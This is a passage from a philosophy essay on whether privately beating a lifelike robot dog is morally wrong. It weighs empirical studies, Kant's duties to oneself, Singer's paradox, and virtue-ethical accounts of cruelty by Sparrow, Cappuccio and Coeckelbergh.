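Witnesses might change too. *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* (Willing, 2025) reports a South Korean study led by Taeshik Gong, in which customers who saw someone mistreat a service robot either came to regard the mistreatment as normal or felt empathy. Gong told Times Higher Education, in *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*, that normalizing such behaviour may affect how customers treat human staff. This is a conjecture, and it would not apply to a beating that nobody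 sees.

None of these experiments measured how people treat a human after abusing a lifelike robot. Together they make it plausible that dealing with machines can make people slightly harsher or less cooperative for a short time, which is far short of cruelty. Gu and colleagues say that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in everyday life.

People's existing attitudes could also lead them to abuse robots. Ouellette (2025), in *From Fiction to Friction*, found that people were more aggressive towards food delivery robots when she presented the robots in a dehumanizing way. If people who think in dehumanizing terms attack robots more readily, a survey might find that robot abusers also treat humans badly, even if abusing robots had not changed them.

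### Video games and cruelty to animals

Because direct evidence is missing, both sides of the debate argue from other kinds of violence. Sweeney points out that people have worried about violent video games for decades, but no one has established that the games cause real violence, and she asks why robots should be different.

Flattery agrees that the evidence on real violence is inconclusive, but thinks the comparison helps his side a little. He cites the American Psychological Association's 2020 resolution on violent video games, which links playing them to more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and to less empathy and helpfulness. He acknowledges that other researchers disagree, including Dowsett and Jackson (2019), who found no link to aggression. He also points out that no ethics committee would approve an experiment that gave players the means to assault someone to see whether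 they would do it. So even if games did cause violence, researchers might not have found it.

That is a good reason not to treat the lack of proof as proof of safety, but it doesn't make the harmful effect any more likely. Aggression in a laboratory may also be no more than a hostile thought or a mild unkindness, which is much less serious than violence. Where researchers only compare people who play violent games with people who don't, any difference in aggression may exist because aggressive people prefer such games.

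Flattery prefers the comparison with animal cruelty, partly because he expects a physical robot to seem more alive than a character on a screen. He says significant evidence links violence to animals with violence to humans, but Sweeney's objection that the two may have a common cause still applies.

A common cause, such as a lack of empathy, could make animal abusers much more likely to abuse people even if abusing animals made nobody worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people in a town of 1,000 lack empathy. Half of them abuse animals and half abuse people, but those who abuse animals are no more likely than the rest of the 100 to abuse people. Among the other 900, one in thirty abuses animals and one in thirty abuses people, again independently. The town then has 80 animal abusers, of whom 26, or about 33%, also abuse people. Of the 920 people who don't abuse animals, 54,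 or about 6%, abuse people. Animal abusers are therefore more than five times as likely as the others to abuse people.

In real populations, a lack of empathy may well cause cruelty to both robots and humans, while abusing robots also makes people somewhat crueler to humans. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare people who were equally lacking in empathy before any abuse began. Otherwise, even a very strong correlation could appear when abusing robots has no effect on how people treat humans.

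The two comparisons resemble the private beating in different ways:

| | Beating a robot dog | Violent video games | Cruelty to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target has a physical body | Yes | No | Yes |
| The target can suffer | No | No | Yes |
| The attacker believes it suffers | No | No | Usually |
| Researchers could ethically assign people to do it | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with safeguards | No |

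Flattery compares robots to animals because he thinks behaviour affects people's reactions more than beliefs do. If Sweeney is right about beliefs, games are the better comparison, because players and robot owners both think nobody is getting hurt. So neither comparison can settle their disagreement.

I think video games are a closer analogue here than cruelty to animals. The owner is certain that his robot feels nothing, whereas a person who tortures a dog usually knows that it suffers and goes on anyway. That willingness could by itself make him dangerous to people. A robot, unlike a game character, has a body, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. Bartneck and Keijsers describe a review of earlier studies that found stronger responses to physical robots than to virtual ones, and later studies that found no difference. In another experiment, people punished a physical robot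 less severely than its virtual copy. A body may therefore increase any effect of abuse, but the evidence from games gives only modest support for such an effect.

### What would settle the matter

A better experiment would randomly assign people to beat a lifelike robot several times a week for a month or two. A comparison group would hit a punchbag for just as long, to separate the effect of ignoring a robot's cowering from the effect of hitting things. Another group would beat a robot of the same shape that showed no signs of pain. Everyone would know that the robots felt nothing. Researchers who did not know which group each participant was in would measure how participants responded to a stranger in distress and how fairly they treated a partner in a game with real money. They would take these measurements before the experiment, immediately afterwards and some months later.

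If people who beat the cowering robot became less kind than the others and stayed that way, that would seriously weaken Sweeney's objection. If they became kinder than people who had hit nothing, that would support the idea that abusing robots releases aggression safely. A well-run study that found no difference would not rule out an effect, but it could show that any effect was too small to support much of a duty.

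Such an experiment would have to be far larger than the early ones. Bartneck and Hu, for example, had only enough robots for 25 students. An experiment needs about 16/*d*² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual significance level. Detecting an effect as large as the one Tey and colleagues found would take about 280 people per group.

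As Bartneck and Keijsers point out, people who damage a robot because an experimenter told them to may be showing obedience, whereas the man with the bat acts on his own initiative. Researchers could partly address this problem by measuring people's empathy when they buy lifelike robots, then following them to see whether those who choose to abuse their robots change more than owners with similar starting scores who don't.

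Serious violence would be much harder to study because it is rare. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that beating a robot every week raised a person's risk of seriously hurting somebody within a year from 2% to 3%. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting this increase. If a single beating raised the risk from 2% to 2.001%, they would need about three billion in each group.

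## Cruelty to robots as a breach of duty to oneself

Testing whether beating a robot once makes a man more dangerous would require three billion people, so nobody will do it. If the private beating is wrong, the reason is probably not what the owner may later do to other people. Kant offers an alternative in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he treats cruelty to animals as a breach of a human being's duty to himself.

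### Kant on crystals and animals

Kant thinks a propensity to destroy beautiful crystals or plants for no good reason is contrary to a person's duty to himself, even though these things feel nothing. In the translation that Svoboda quotes, this propensity weakens the disposition to love something "even apart from any intention to use it", a feeling that is "not itself moral" but prepares the way for morality. Kant calls cruelty to animals "far more intimately opposed" to a person's duty to himself, because it dulls his "shared feeling of their suffering" and gradually uproots a predisposition that helps him treat other people well.

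Higher Philosophy's *Criticism*, a teaching page on Kant's ethics, reprints the limits Kant sets on how people may treat animals. People may kill animals quickly and painlessly, and may make them work within their strength. They may not perform agonizing experiments on animals out of mere curiosity when the same end could be reached without them. Kant even expects people to be grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service, but he insists that this is a duty they owe only to themselves.

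Kant thinks that people who believe they owe something to a dog mistake a duty *regarding* the dog for a duty *to* it, an error he calls an amphiboly. According to Tonetto, Kant thinks people can make the same mistake about minerals, plants, angels and God. Alexander Broadie and Elizabeth Pybus quote his reason in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974), which is that a duty to someone is "moral necessitation by that subject's will". In Kant's view, a dog can want things, but its wanting them cannot put anyone under an obligation.

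This diagnosis also fits someone who feels that he owes it to a robot dog not to hit it. Kant would say that he is wrong to think he owes this to the robot, but that he may still have a duty to himself not to hit it.

### Advice or duty

On the most common reading of Kant, which Svoboda calls the orthodox interpretation, cruelty to animals is bad only because it makes people more likely to fail in their duties to other humans. This is the cruel habits argument again, and Kant's remark about relations with other people encourages this reading.

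Svoboda objects that this reading leaves Kant with only advice, not a duty. He uses Kant's own example of a benefactor who is indifferent by temperament to the suffering of others but helps them because he ought to. Helping may be harder for him than for a warmer person, but he still does everything he owes others. A man who has lost his sympathy by tormenting animals could do the same. Keeping his sympathy would have made his duties to other people easier, but those duties did not require him to keep it.

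The example shows that some people can act well without sympathy, but others may still need it. A man who knows that only his horror of causing pain keeps him from hitting his children can hardly treat that horror as an optional aid. So on the common reading, some people can still have a duty, though not anyone who is sure of behaving well without sympathy.

Kant's wording suggests that he meant something stronger. He writes that a person "has a duty to refrain" from cruelty to animals, and in his lectures he calls tormenting them "demeaning to ourselves". Guyer (1991), in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, describes how Kant's view changed. In the earlier lectures, Kant told students that nobody should destroy what someone else could still use, because people owed consideration to their neighbour and not to the thing itself. By the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he had based the duty on the agent's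 own character.

Guyer connects this to a change in Kant's view of feelings. Kant's earlier works can give the impression that people should do their duty whatever they feel. He later held that reason can and should shape feelings, and that perfecting oneself includes preserving and developing the feelings that favour morality. On this view, the cold-hearted benefactor does all he owes to others but fails himself if he never tries to become warmer, and a man who makes himself cold by beating dogs fails himself more plainly.

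Whether a single beating breaches this duty depends on how strict the duty is. Kant lists it among the perfect duties, which usually forbid particular acts, but Guyer finds it also resembles the more flexible imperfect duties. Kant compares preserving one's character to staying healthy and improving it to growing rich. If the owner of the robot dog has to preserve his character, one beating that damages it is a breach. But if he only has to improve it, he might say he does so by volunteering at an animal shelter.

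*Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) treats perfect duties to oneself as central and links them to human dignity. One could extend this to claim that cruelty is beneath a human being, as Kant thought grovelling was, even if it doesn't change the person's character. Even a single beating would then be wrong. However, Kant's list of things beneath human dignity gives us reason to doubt this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves*, the list includes accepting favours and falling into poverty, and he condemned sex between men or between women as a crime against humanity in one's own person. Disgust at an act is poor evidence that it degrades anybody, and disgust may be a large part of what people feel about the man with the bat.

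### Svoboda's derivation

Svoboda does not rely on dignity. He starts from the duty to perfect one's own character and derives a prohibition from it. His argument uses Kant's notion of a maxim, the principle on which a person acts, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A person owes it to himself to adopt the maxim of striving to develop virtuous dispositions.
2. Nobody may act in ways that are inconsistent with a maxim he is obliged to adopt.
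3. Acts that erode a person's virtues or develop vices in him are inconsistent with this maxim.
4. Anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to a non-human organism erodes his virtue, develops a vice, or both.
5. So nobody may knowingly cause unnecessary harm to a non-human organism.

Svoboda considers harm unnecessary if the act's purpose is trivial or if some reasonable, less harmful means would achieve it. Tearing up a flower bed for amusement causes unnecessary harm because the purpose is trivial. He thinks the conclusion would also require many people to stop eating meat, since they could feed themselves with less harm.

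The argument from duties to oneself applies even to people whom the cruel habits argument does not cover. Svoboda describes a "principled anthropocentrist" who has trained himself to see animals as utterly different from humans. He tortures kittens for fun but is no danger to people. If the only objection to cruelty is the risk to humans, he has no moral reason to stop, but a duty to himself to cultivate benevolence would give him one.

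The same holds for two of the earlier cases about robots. The last person alive has nobody left to hurt, but he still has his own character to look after. A man who is already as brutal as he can be won't get any worse, but the maxim requires him to *strive* to get better, and he isn't doing that if he keeps beating robots with a bat.

### Rebuilding the argument for robots

As it stands, though, the argument doesn't protect the robot dog, because the fourth step is about organisms. Svoboda includes plants, which presumably feel nothing, and suggests that destroying them for trivial ends weakens a person's humility. Unlike a robot dog, which can only break, a plant can flourish or wither, so the restriction to organisms isn't arbitrary.

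If "harm to an organism" were replaced with "damage to a robot", there would be no obvious reason to stop at robots. The new step would also count against someone who smashes an old printer for fun before throwing it out, which may be childish, but few people would compare it to beating a dog. Neil Jordan's CEME essay has a similar difficulty. Jordan says that the woman who attacks the robot that took her job shows irascibility, perhaps envy, and too little self-control, and that she harms her own character. All of this could be true if she had attacked a printer, so the explanation doesn't depend on the robot's cowering.

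A better replacement would mention the cowering:

- *Revised fourth step.* If a person treats something as if to make it suffer, he erodes his virtue, develops a vice, or both, even if he knows that it cannot suffer.

A person treats a robot this way when he does something to it that would hurt an animal that behaved similarly, partly because he wants it to show signs of pain. A rough test is whether he would be disappointed if the robot fell silent. The man with the bat would be, since otherwise a punchbag would have served him just as well. The engineers who kicked Spot would have been delighted if it had barely moved, so the revised step doesn't apply to them. Nor does it apply to someone who takes a whimpering robot apart for its components, since she would probably like the whimpering to stop.

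The defender of this argument must then show that such treatment changes a person's character. Svoboda offers his original principle as plausible but gives no experimental evidence for it. It is plausible partly because a man who tortures a kitten is ignoring a creature he knows he is hurting, and this reason doesn't apply to the robot's owner, who isn't ignoring anybody. The trial proposed in the previous section would test the revised step quite directly, because it would measure how people respond to a stranger in distress. A change in feeling would be enough to support that step, even if none of the participants ever behaved worse.

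Beating a robot once would presumably have little or no effect on a person's virtue. If every slight erosion of virtue were a breach of duty, spending an afternoon with sarcastic friends would be one too. The argument therefore needs a threshold, and a single private beating may fall below it.

The argument also requires that the trait worn away be a virtue. An actor playing Othello smothers Desdemona every night and wants her gasps to be convincing, but nobody thinks he is neglecting his moral perfection. Perhaps he has learned to keep his sympathy for people who are really in pain. If beating robots taught the owner only that, he would lose nothing he had a duty to himself to keep. A defender can reply that the owner enjoys the apparent suffering, whereas the actor only portrays someone causing it. This seems right, but the reply concerns what the owner enjoys, and it would be true even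 if the beating had no effect on his character.

As long as the revised step is about causes, the argument also has the same problem as the cruel habits argument, because cruelty might make some people gentler. In *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, Timmermann (2005) cites Allen Wood's remark that Kant's original argument would then apparently make it a duty to torture puppies and kittens. Basing the argument on a duty to oneself instead of a duty to other people doesn't help, since an owner who became gentler by beating his robot would be perfecting himself.

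Timmermann thinks indirect duties are duties only in a loose sense. If I owe you money and can repay you only by cheque, I have to write one, even though writing cheques isn't good in itself. Likewise, leaving the robot dog alone would matter only as a means of looking after oneself. That doesn't make it optional, but the obligation disappears if the owner can look after his character just as well without leaving the robot alone.

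### Whether a robot is more like the animal or the crystal

Like the robot dog, Kant's crystal feels nothing, so Kant, at least, thought that a duty to oneself could concern things that don't suffer. But the two cases differ in what a person loses. Guyer explains that people learn from beauty to enjoy something without wanting anything from it, which prepares them for morality, where they must also set their own interests aside. Smashing a beautiful robot dog might damage this capacity, but so might smashing a beautiful vase. This reasoning also gives no grounds for protecting an ugly robot, even one that cowers pitifully.

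It isn't clear that Kant would have extended the argument to manufactured things. Timmermann points out that all of Kant's lifeless examples come from nature, and that he never mentions a duty not to destroy an artefact. Perhaps Kant thought that breaking artefacts did no psychological harm, or perhaps crystals were just his favourite examples of beautiful things. Tonetto quotes a student's notes from Kant's lectures, in which Kant condemns the inclination to destroy useful objects without need, but these too are natural objects.

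The comparison with animals explains why a robot's cowering matters. Kant speaks of sharing the animal's suffering, so his argument, taken literally, doesn't apply to a robot dog, which doesn't suffer. But his concern is with what happens to the person's sympathy, and a person can feel sympathy for a robot by mistake, or even while knowing that it feels nothing. Flattery argues that moral feelings respond more to behaviour than to beliefs. If that is right, and if people feel the same sympathy for a yelping robot as for a yelping dog, they could dull that sympathy by being cruel to either.

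So the robot fits the animal case better, provided that sympathy for robots is the same kind of sympathy people feel for real pain. If it is more like their sympathy for characters in films, as Sweeney thinks, a man might wear it out completely without becoming less sensitive to real pain.

### Whether people can release themselves

All of this assumes that people can owe duties to themselves. The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that the idea is incoherent, using three claims that each look obvious:

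1. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against him.
2. Anyone who has a right against somebody can give it up, and so release him from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from an obligation.

If the owner of the robot dog had a duty to himself not to beat it, he would also hold the matching right, so he could release himself from the duty at any time by waiving that right. But a duty that he can cancel whenever he likes doesn't bind him. Marcus Singer concluded from this that there are no duties to oneself.

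*The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020) rejects the third claim and argues that people can release themselves. This may save duties to oneself in general, but it does little to show that the man with the bat acts wrongly, since he would happily release himself. A release might not count if he made it in a rage, just as a contract may not count if someone signs it drunk, but Sparrow's man bought the robot in order to beat it, so he had plenty of time to release himself calmly.

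Kant noticed a version of the puzzle. His answer, as Guyer reports it, is that a human being is both a rational being and a creature of feeling and impulse, and that his reason can place the rest of him under an obligation. On this view, the owner's desire to beat the robot can't release him, because it is one of the things his reason is supposed to govern. Similarly, a craving for a cigarette doesn't cancel a man's resolution to give up smoking, but he could cancel it by thinking it over and deciding to go on smoking. Kant therefore has to hold that no amount of thinking could entitle a person to give up on his own character. He did believe this, but Marcus Singer's opponents need an argument for it.

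A simpler answer is that the owner has a duty but doesn't owe it to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* notes that many philosophers have turned duties to oneself into duties merely *regarding* oneself. The owner would then have to look after his character, but nobody, including him, could waive the duty, because nobody would hold a right against him. A deontologist who accepts this has to give up the premise that every duty is a duty to one or more human beings. Svoboda's definition of an indirect duty would also have to change, because it requires somebody to whom the agent owes something. These changes seem small, and this is probably the best answer for someone who wants to condemn the private beating.

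The encyclopedia also mentions that such duties could be treated as part of a duty to benefit others, just as a lifeguard swims laps to stay fit for rescues. The owner would then have to preserve his sympathy for the sake of people he might meet. But his duty would again depend on other people, which the duty to oneself was supposed to avoid.

### Wrong reasons and sham rights

Many people dislike Kant's account of animals even if they accept duties to oneself. Peter Singer, in a passage Svoboda quotes, grants that kindness to animals and to humans may often go together, but calls it "thoroughly speciesist" to make this the real reason for being kind to animals. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer was harsher. Higher Philosophy quotes his complaint that Kant wants people to feel sympathy for animals only as practice for feeling it towards humans, a view he found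 "revolting and abominable".

Svoboda agrees that this objection has some force against the common reading of Kant. A critic could say of Svoboda's own account that sparing a dog to protect one's virtue is selfish. He answers that nobody can become benevolent without sincerely caring how others fare, just as nobody becomes a good friend by ignoring what the friend needs. A person who really tries to be benevolent will therefore care about the dog for its own sake.

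This reply doesn't apply to the robot dog, which doesn't fare well or badly in any way that a benevolent person could care about. But the objection is also much weaker for the robot. When a man beats a real dog, an obviously better reason for him to stop is that it hurts the dog, so an account that mentions only his character seems to overlook the victim. That better reason is absent when he beats a robot that feels nothing. Schopenhauer was indignant at the idea of using a living creature to practise sympathy, but it is hard to be indignant about using a machine that way.

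Critics also complain that indirect arguments give robots only sham rights. Flattery discusses three versions of this complaint, all aimed at the cruel habits argument, though they would apply equally to the argument from a duty to oneself. Coeckelbergh thinks the reason for giving something moral consideration should be at least partly its own well-being or status. John-Stewart Gordon calls it a "great weakness" that the robot itself has no moral claim. Gunkel objects that protecting robots for our own sake "instrumentalizes others".

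Flattery replies that the argument assumes robots have no moral status. If they have none, there is no "other" to treat as an instrument and no claim to deny. A critic can reject the assumption, but must then show that the robot has moral status, which the sham-rights complaint doesn't do.

The dispute is also partly about the word "rights". Flattery uses it for any protection that a society gives a being, including a tenant's right to a parking space. Someone who finds this misleading for robots can speak of rules about robots instead without changing the argument. The choice of words matters more for animals, because a creature that can suffer may have a real claim that the term "indirect right" would conceal.

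Even so, one version of the wrong-reason objection applies to robots. If the owner could take a pill beforehand that kept the beating from affecting his character, the revised argument would give no reason to condemn him, but many people would still think the beating was just as bad. They might say that if beating the robot corrupts him, it does so because there is already something vicious about wanting to see it cower. In that case, the damage to his character results from what is wrong with the beating, so it can't explain why the beating is wrong.

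## Whether an act can be cruel when nothing suffers

Suppose the owner of a robot dog took a pill to protect his character before beating the dog with a bat. If the beating would seem just as bad as it would without the pill, people must be objecting to what he wants as he does it. Most would call him cruel, but some definitions of cruelty require somebody to suffer, and the robot dog feels nothing.

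### What cruelty requires

Delon (2010), in *Le paradoxe de la cruauté*, counts behaviour as cruel to the extent that the harm it does is intentional and gratuitous, meaning useless or avoidable. Hitting the robot dog with a bat damages it, but damage alone can't be the harm this definition requires, because then smashing a vase for fun would be cruel to the vase.

In *Cruelty in Criminal Law*, Barrozo (2015) finds four conceptions of cruelty in legal sources. Two concern the victim, who either feels severe pain or distress or is treated in a way that violates human dignity. The robot dog has neither feelings nor human dignity. The other two concern the person who acts. The Roman philosopher Seneca defined cruelty as excess in punishing, and said that someone who tortures strangers for pleasure is savage, not cruel. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas added that a cruel punisher delights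 in the torments he inflicts. The man with the bat isn't punishing anybody, so Seneca would presumably call him savage at most. Barrozo points out that these two conceptions also presuppose a victim who suffers.

*Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* (2022) defines cruelty as a disposition to delight in inflicting suffering on others, and identifies it with what psychologists call everyday sadism. On this theory, cruelty belongs primarily to people, and their actions are not always a reliable sign of it. A sadist is still cruel while asleep, so a person can be cruel when nothing is suffering. But the delight must be in inflicting suffering, and nobody does that by hitting a robot. Beating a robot might therefore be evidence that its owner is cruel without being an act of cruelty.

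According to the same paper, a person can be cruel without understanding the victim's moral standing. For example, a man who thinks dogs don't matter can still be cruel to one. This doesn't settle the robot case, because the owner judges the robot's standing correctly when he believes that it feels nothing.

A robot's owner also can't be cruel through indifference. A farmer who hears a lamb in pain and doesn't care may be cruel even if he takes no pleasure in it. But an owner who ignores a robot's yelps isn't ignoring any pain, so we can't infer from his lack of concern how he would respond to a real dog. If he is cruel, it must be because of what he wants or enjoys.

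### The unloaded gun

Suppose two men each creep up on a sleeping neighbour, point an unloaded gun at him and pull the trigger. One thinks the gun is loaded, so he has tried to commit murder and failed only by luck. The other knows it is empty and enjoys imagining the shot. Whatever we think of him, he hasn't tried to kill anybody.

Sparrow compares cruelty to robots with attempted murder. He says a bumbling attempt is nearly as bad as a successful one, because a hopeless method doesn't make the motive any better. Cruelty to a robot is bound to fail, since the robot doesn't suffer, but he thinks this makes it hardly less cruel.

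The comparison works well for someone who believes the robot might feel. A man who buys a lifelike robot dog and beats it because he thinks it can suffer has tried to torture an animal. But the man with the bat is certain that the robot can't suffer. Like the man who knows his gun is empty, he isn't trying to cause the harm, so the beating isn't a failed attempt.

Still, many people would think badly of the man with the empty gun. He didn't intend his neighbour's death, but he took pleasure in the thought of it. People can wish for things they know aren't happening and enjoy imagining them. Sparrow's main argument depends on this and doesn't need the comparison with attempts.

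### Cruelty as a fault of character

Sparrow, arguing as a virtue ethicist, holds that virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies. An envious man who never acts on his envy is still envious. The case against the private beating then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's vices consist partly in what he enjoys and imagines, not only in what he does to others.
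2. Taking pleasure in "torturing" something that behaves like a dog is part of being cruel.
3. An act that expresses a vice deserves moral criticism for that reason.
4. So the beating deserves moral criticism, even if nothing suffers and the owner never treats anyone worse because of it.

The argument does not depend on how the owner behaves later, so neither the pill nor the fact that he does it only once makes a difference. It applies even to the last person alive.

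Ordinary people sometimes reason this way too. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, participants who scored low on a measure of progressivism tended to judge the character of the person abusing the robot. Those who scored high tended to think about the future, which is closer to the cruel habits argument.

The second step is doubtful because a person can enjoy a representation without enjoying what it represents. Someone watching a thriller may love the scene in which the killer climbs the stairs while hoping that the victim escapes. Sparrow even says that "enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical", which taken literally would mean that most readers of crime novels are acting unethically.

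For the second step to be true, the owner has to enjoy the suffering that the robot's cries represent, and not just the performance. One way to tell is to ask how he would feel if he later learned that the robot had felt every blow. He was enjoying only a performance, perhaps a nasty one, if he would be horrified, but if he would be delighted, it is hard to see why "cruel" wouldn't apply to him. The rage of the man in Sparrow's example makes him sound more like someone who wants the robot to hurt. But people also lose their tempers with cars, so the rage alone doesn't prove that he does.

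### Why a robot differs from a punchbag

A critic of virtue ethics can ask why only robots should call for restraint. Coeckelbergh once objected that the theory has no clear way to say which objects deserve virtuous treatment, or why. Cappuccio and colleagues answer with social recognition theory, which holds that people's sense of who they are depends on how others acknowledge them. Unlike a car, a social robot seems to notice its user and respond to him, usually as a servant responds to a master.

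Cappuccio and colleagues expect that being a robot's master will breed a sense of entitlement, though they admit that the evidence is sparse. The master has authority merely because he is human, without the expertise or accountability that normally go with it, and a robot that obeys blindly will never question him. They also find it paradoxical that manufacturers encourage people to invest emotionally in a robot as if it were a companion, yet expect them to use and discard it as a tool. The more lifelike the robot, the more its owner resembles a slaveholder, at least in his own experience.

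This helps explain what the man with the bat gets from his robot that he can't get from a punchbag. When the robot cowers, it seems to acknowledge his power over it, which may be exactly what he paid for. The same point also explains why beating a robot is worse than smashing a printer, since a printer never appears to be afraid.

An obvious reply is that a sensible person knows the robot isn't really acknowledging him. Cappuccio and colleagues answer that this knowledge doesn't protect him, because people form moral habits largely without reflection. They may be right, but their answer makes the objection depend again on effects that the pill would remove. Recognition supports the case against the private beating better when it is used to explain what the owner enjoys, which is being feared.

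It also needs that reading to deal with the exception Cappuccio and colleagues make for a worker who dismantles old robots or kicks prototypes to test their balance. They excuse him because he has never had a social relationship with the robots and his job requires him not to form one. The man with the bat might have had no relationship with his robot either, if he started hitting it as soon as he took it out of the box. He differs from the worker because he wants the robot to respond as a victim would.

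Cappuccio and colleagues don't turn their account into a prohibition. They think no maxim could settle in advance when violently destroying a social robot is vicious. A man who collects sex robots in order to rape and torture them is almost certainly vicious, they say, but we should judge someone differently if he does the same things in a supervised programme to overcome his violent tendencies. They also don't want to censor what adults do with their robots in private. So they could criticize the man with the bat, and perhaps urge him to see a counsellor, without saying he has broken a duty.

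### Why kindness to a robot earns no praise

Sparrow thinks people can show real vices in how they treat robots, but not real virtues. He sees nothing admirable, for example, in an owner who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks" and speaks to it in a kind voice.

Part of Sparrow's explanation is that people are rightly more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. Following Aristotle, he says there are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be a sham. Overlooking vice also does more harm than overlooking virtue, because a cruel person whom nobody criticizes will probably carry on, whereas a kind person will probably stay kind even if nobody notices. He thinks this is why a botched murder seems nearly as bad as a successful one, while a botched rescue gets much less credit than a successful one, especially if it never had a chance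 of working.

This might explain why kindness to a robot deserves less praise than kindness to a dog, but not why it deserves none. To explain that, Sparrow uses practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what is good in life and how to act on it in a particular situation. All virtues require it. Kindness aims to make some creature better off, and a person with practical wisdom knows that a robot can't be better off. Vice requires no such understanding, so cruelty to a robot can be real cruelty even if it is pointless.

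Sparrow allows exceptions. Someone who winces when she sees a man kick a robot dog may be showing her concern for real dogs. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a dog might also show real kindness to it. But Sparrow thinks engineers are a long way from building a robot that could fool people for more than a moment.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that if people are slow to praise virtue, perhaps they ought to praise it more. He likens treating a robot kindly to training in a flight simulator, which gives pilots real skills. He argues that vice requires knowledge too, because someone who deliberately does wrong must know how to do it and why it is wrong.

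The comparison with pilots doesn't refute Sparrow's view, because he accepts that practising on a robot might make someone kind. He denies only that the practice is itself kindness, just as a pilot in a simulator is learning to fly but isn't flying.

Coeckelbergh's argument about knowledge is more serious, but it also counts against the claim that cruelty to robots is vicious. If vice means knowingly doing harm, an owner who knows he is harming nothing isn't acting viciously. Sparrow would have to answer that the owner is still vicious because he knows what suffering is and enjoys the thought of it.

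Coeckelbergh also doubts that a virtue matters much if it has no consequences. He imagines an isolated agent who can't affect the world, and asks whether it would make sense to call this agent virtuous. If it wouldn't, it is hard to see why the last person alive should count as vicious for beating a robot. But the isolated agent might have a good or bad character that we just can't detect. A castaway who spends his days gloating over the drowning of his shipmates seems worse than one who grieves for them, even if neither is ever rescued.

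Sparrow's asymmetry is convenient for a deontologist because it suggests that a duty not to be cruel to robots wouldn't imply a duty to be kind to them. For example, an owner who leaves her robot dog in a cupboard for ten years would do nothing wrong.

### Putting the owner's maxim to Kant's test

Cappuccio and colleagues take no position on whether a deontologist could incorporate their account, though they mention that virtuous behaviour might be a deontological obligation. Kant's theory offers a way to try, because he judges an act by its maxim. Under his universal law test, people should act only on maxims they could at the same time will as laws for everyone.

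A maxim can fail this test in two ways. Sometimes a world in which everybody acted on it would be impossible. If everyone made lying promises like Kant's borrower, nobody would believe them, so nobody could borrow money that way. In other cases the world is possible, but nobody could rationally want it. People could all refuse to help one another, but anyone may one day need help, so a person who willed such a world would be willing that nobody help him even if he needed it.

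Now suppose the owner's maxim is "I will torment robots for amusement". If everyone acted on it, manufacturers would presumably sell more robots, and he could go on beating his. He doesn't need other people to leave their robots alone in the way a liar needs other people to be honest. He could also will that world without giving up anything he needs, because he will never be a robot dog. He would have a reason to reject it if widespread robot abuse made people crueller to each other, but that is the causal claim from the cruel habits argument, and without it the maxim leads to no contradiction.

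Strictly, he can't set out to *torment* something he is certain can't suffer, so a more accurate maxim would be "I will make machines act as if they were suffering, because I enjoy it". This maxim produces no contradiction either.

Passing Kant's universal law test doesn't show that beating a robot dog is permissible. The maxim "I will torment dogs for amusement" passes for the same reasons, since the person who adopts it will never be a dog. Kant condemned cruelty to animals as a breach of duty to oneself, but anyone who relied on the universal law test alone would have to permit it.

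The result changes if the maxim is broader. "I will torment whatever I can, for amusement" covers human beings, and nobody could rationally will a world in which other people acted on that maxim towards him. Whether this is the owner's maxim depends on what he would do in other circumstances. If he would drop the bat on learning that the robot could feel, his maxim is only about machines, and the test does not condemn it. If he would carry on, and spares people only because he fears the police, the broad maxim may be his. The test then condemns his maxim, but he would be acting on the same one if he tormented a person, so his choice of a robot is almost incidental.

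### A rule against acting on a wish for suffering

A deontologist could skip the test and propose a duty not to act on a wish that something should suffer for its own sake. The owner can't intend to hurt a robot that he is certain can't feel, but he can still hit it because he wishes it could feel the blows. Similarly, a widow may set a place at the table for her husband because she wishes he were coming home, although she knows he isn't.

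This rule forbids the private beating if the owner would be delighted to learn that the robot had felt it, but not if he would be horrified.

Ross would object that duties concern what people do, not why they do it, because nobody can choose their motives. But the rule only forbids the owner from picking up the bat to act on his wish, so he can obey it by leaving the robot alone, whatever he feels.

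The rule also sometimes disagrees with virtue ethics. A gentle man who beats a robot once because he wants it to suffer breaks the rule, but a single outburst may reveal little about his character. An engineer who kicks a robot only to test its balance keeps the rule, even if she secretly enjoys its whimpering, but a virtue ethicist could still object to her enjoyment. The rule is about conduct, so it doesn't merely restate Sparrow's view.

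A rule against cruelty is harder to justify when nothing present can suffer. With real dogs, the rule protects animals from people who want to hurt them, but with a robot dog that cannot suffer, it protects nobody. A deontologist who says that beating the robot is wrong because it is cruel is relying on virtue ethics. If she says instead that the owner owes it to himself not to beat the robot, she has to explain why he cannot waive that duty and what exactly he loses by breaking it.

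She might say instead that suffering is bad, and that acting on a wish for it shows contempt for everyone who can suffer, even if none of them is present. A comparable case is a man who hears about an earthquake and opens a bottle of champagne, alone, to celebrate the deaths. Most people would be appalled. Some would add that opening the bottle was wrong, and others would say only that he must be a dreadful man.

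The rule can therefore take the form of a duty, but it is plausible mostly because of a judgement about character. A Kantian may not mind this, since Kantians already think that the purpose of an act is part of what makes it right or wrong. But it should trouble anyone who thinks that every duty is owed to somebody, because it is very hard to say to whom the champagne drinker owes his restraint.

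### The sceptical explanation

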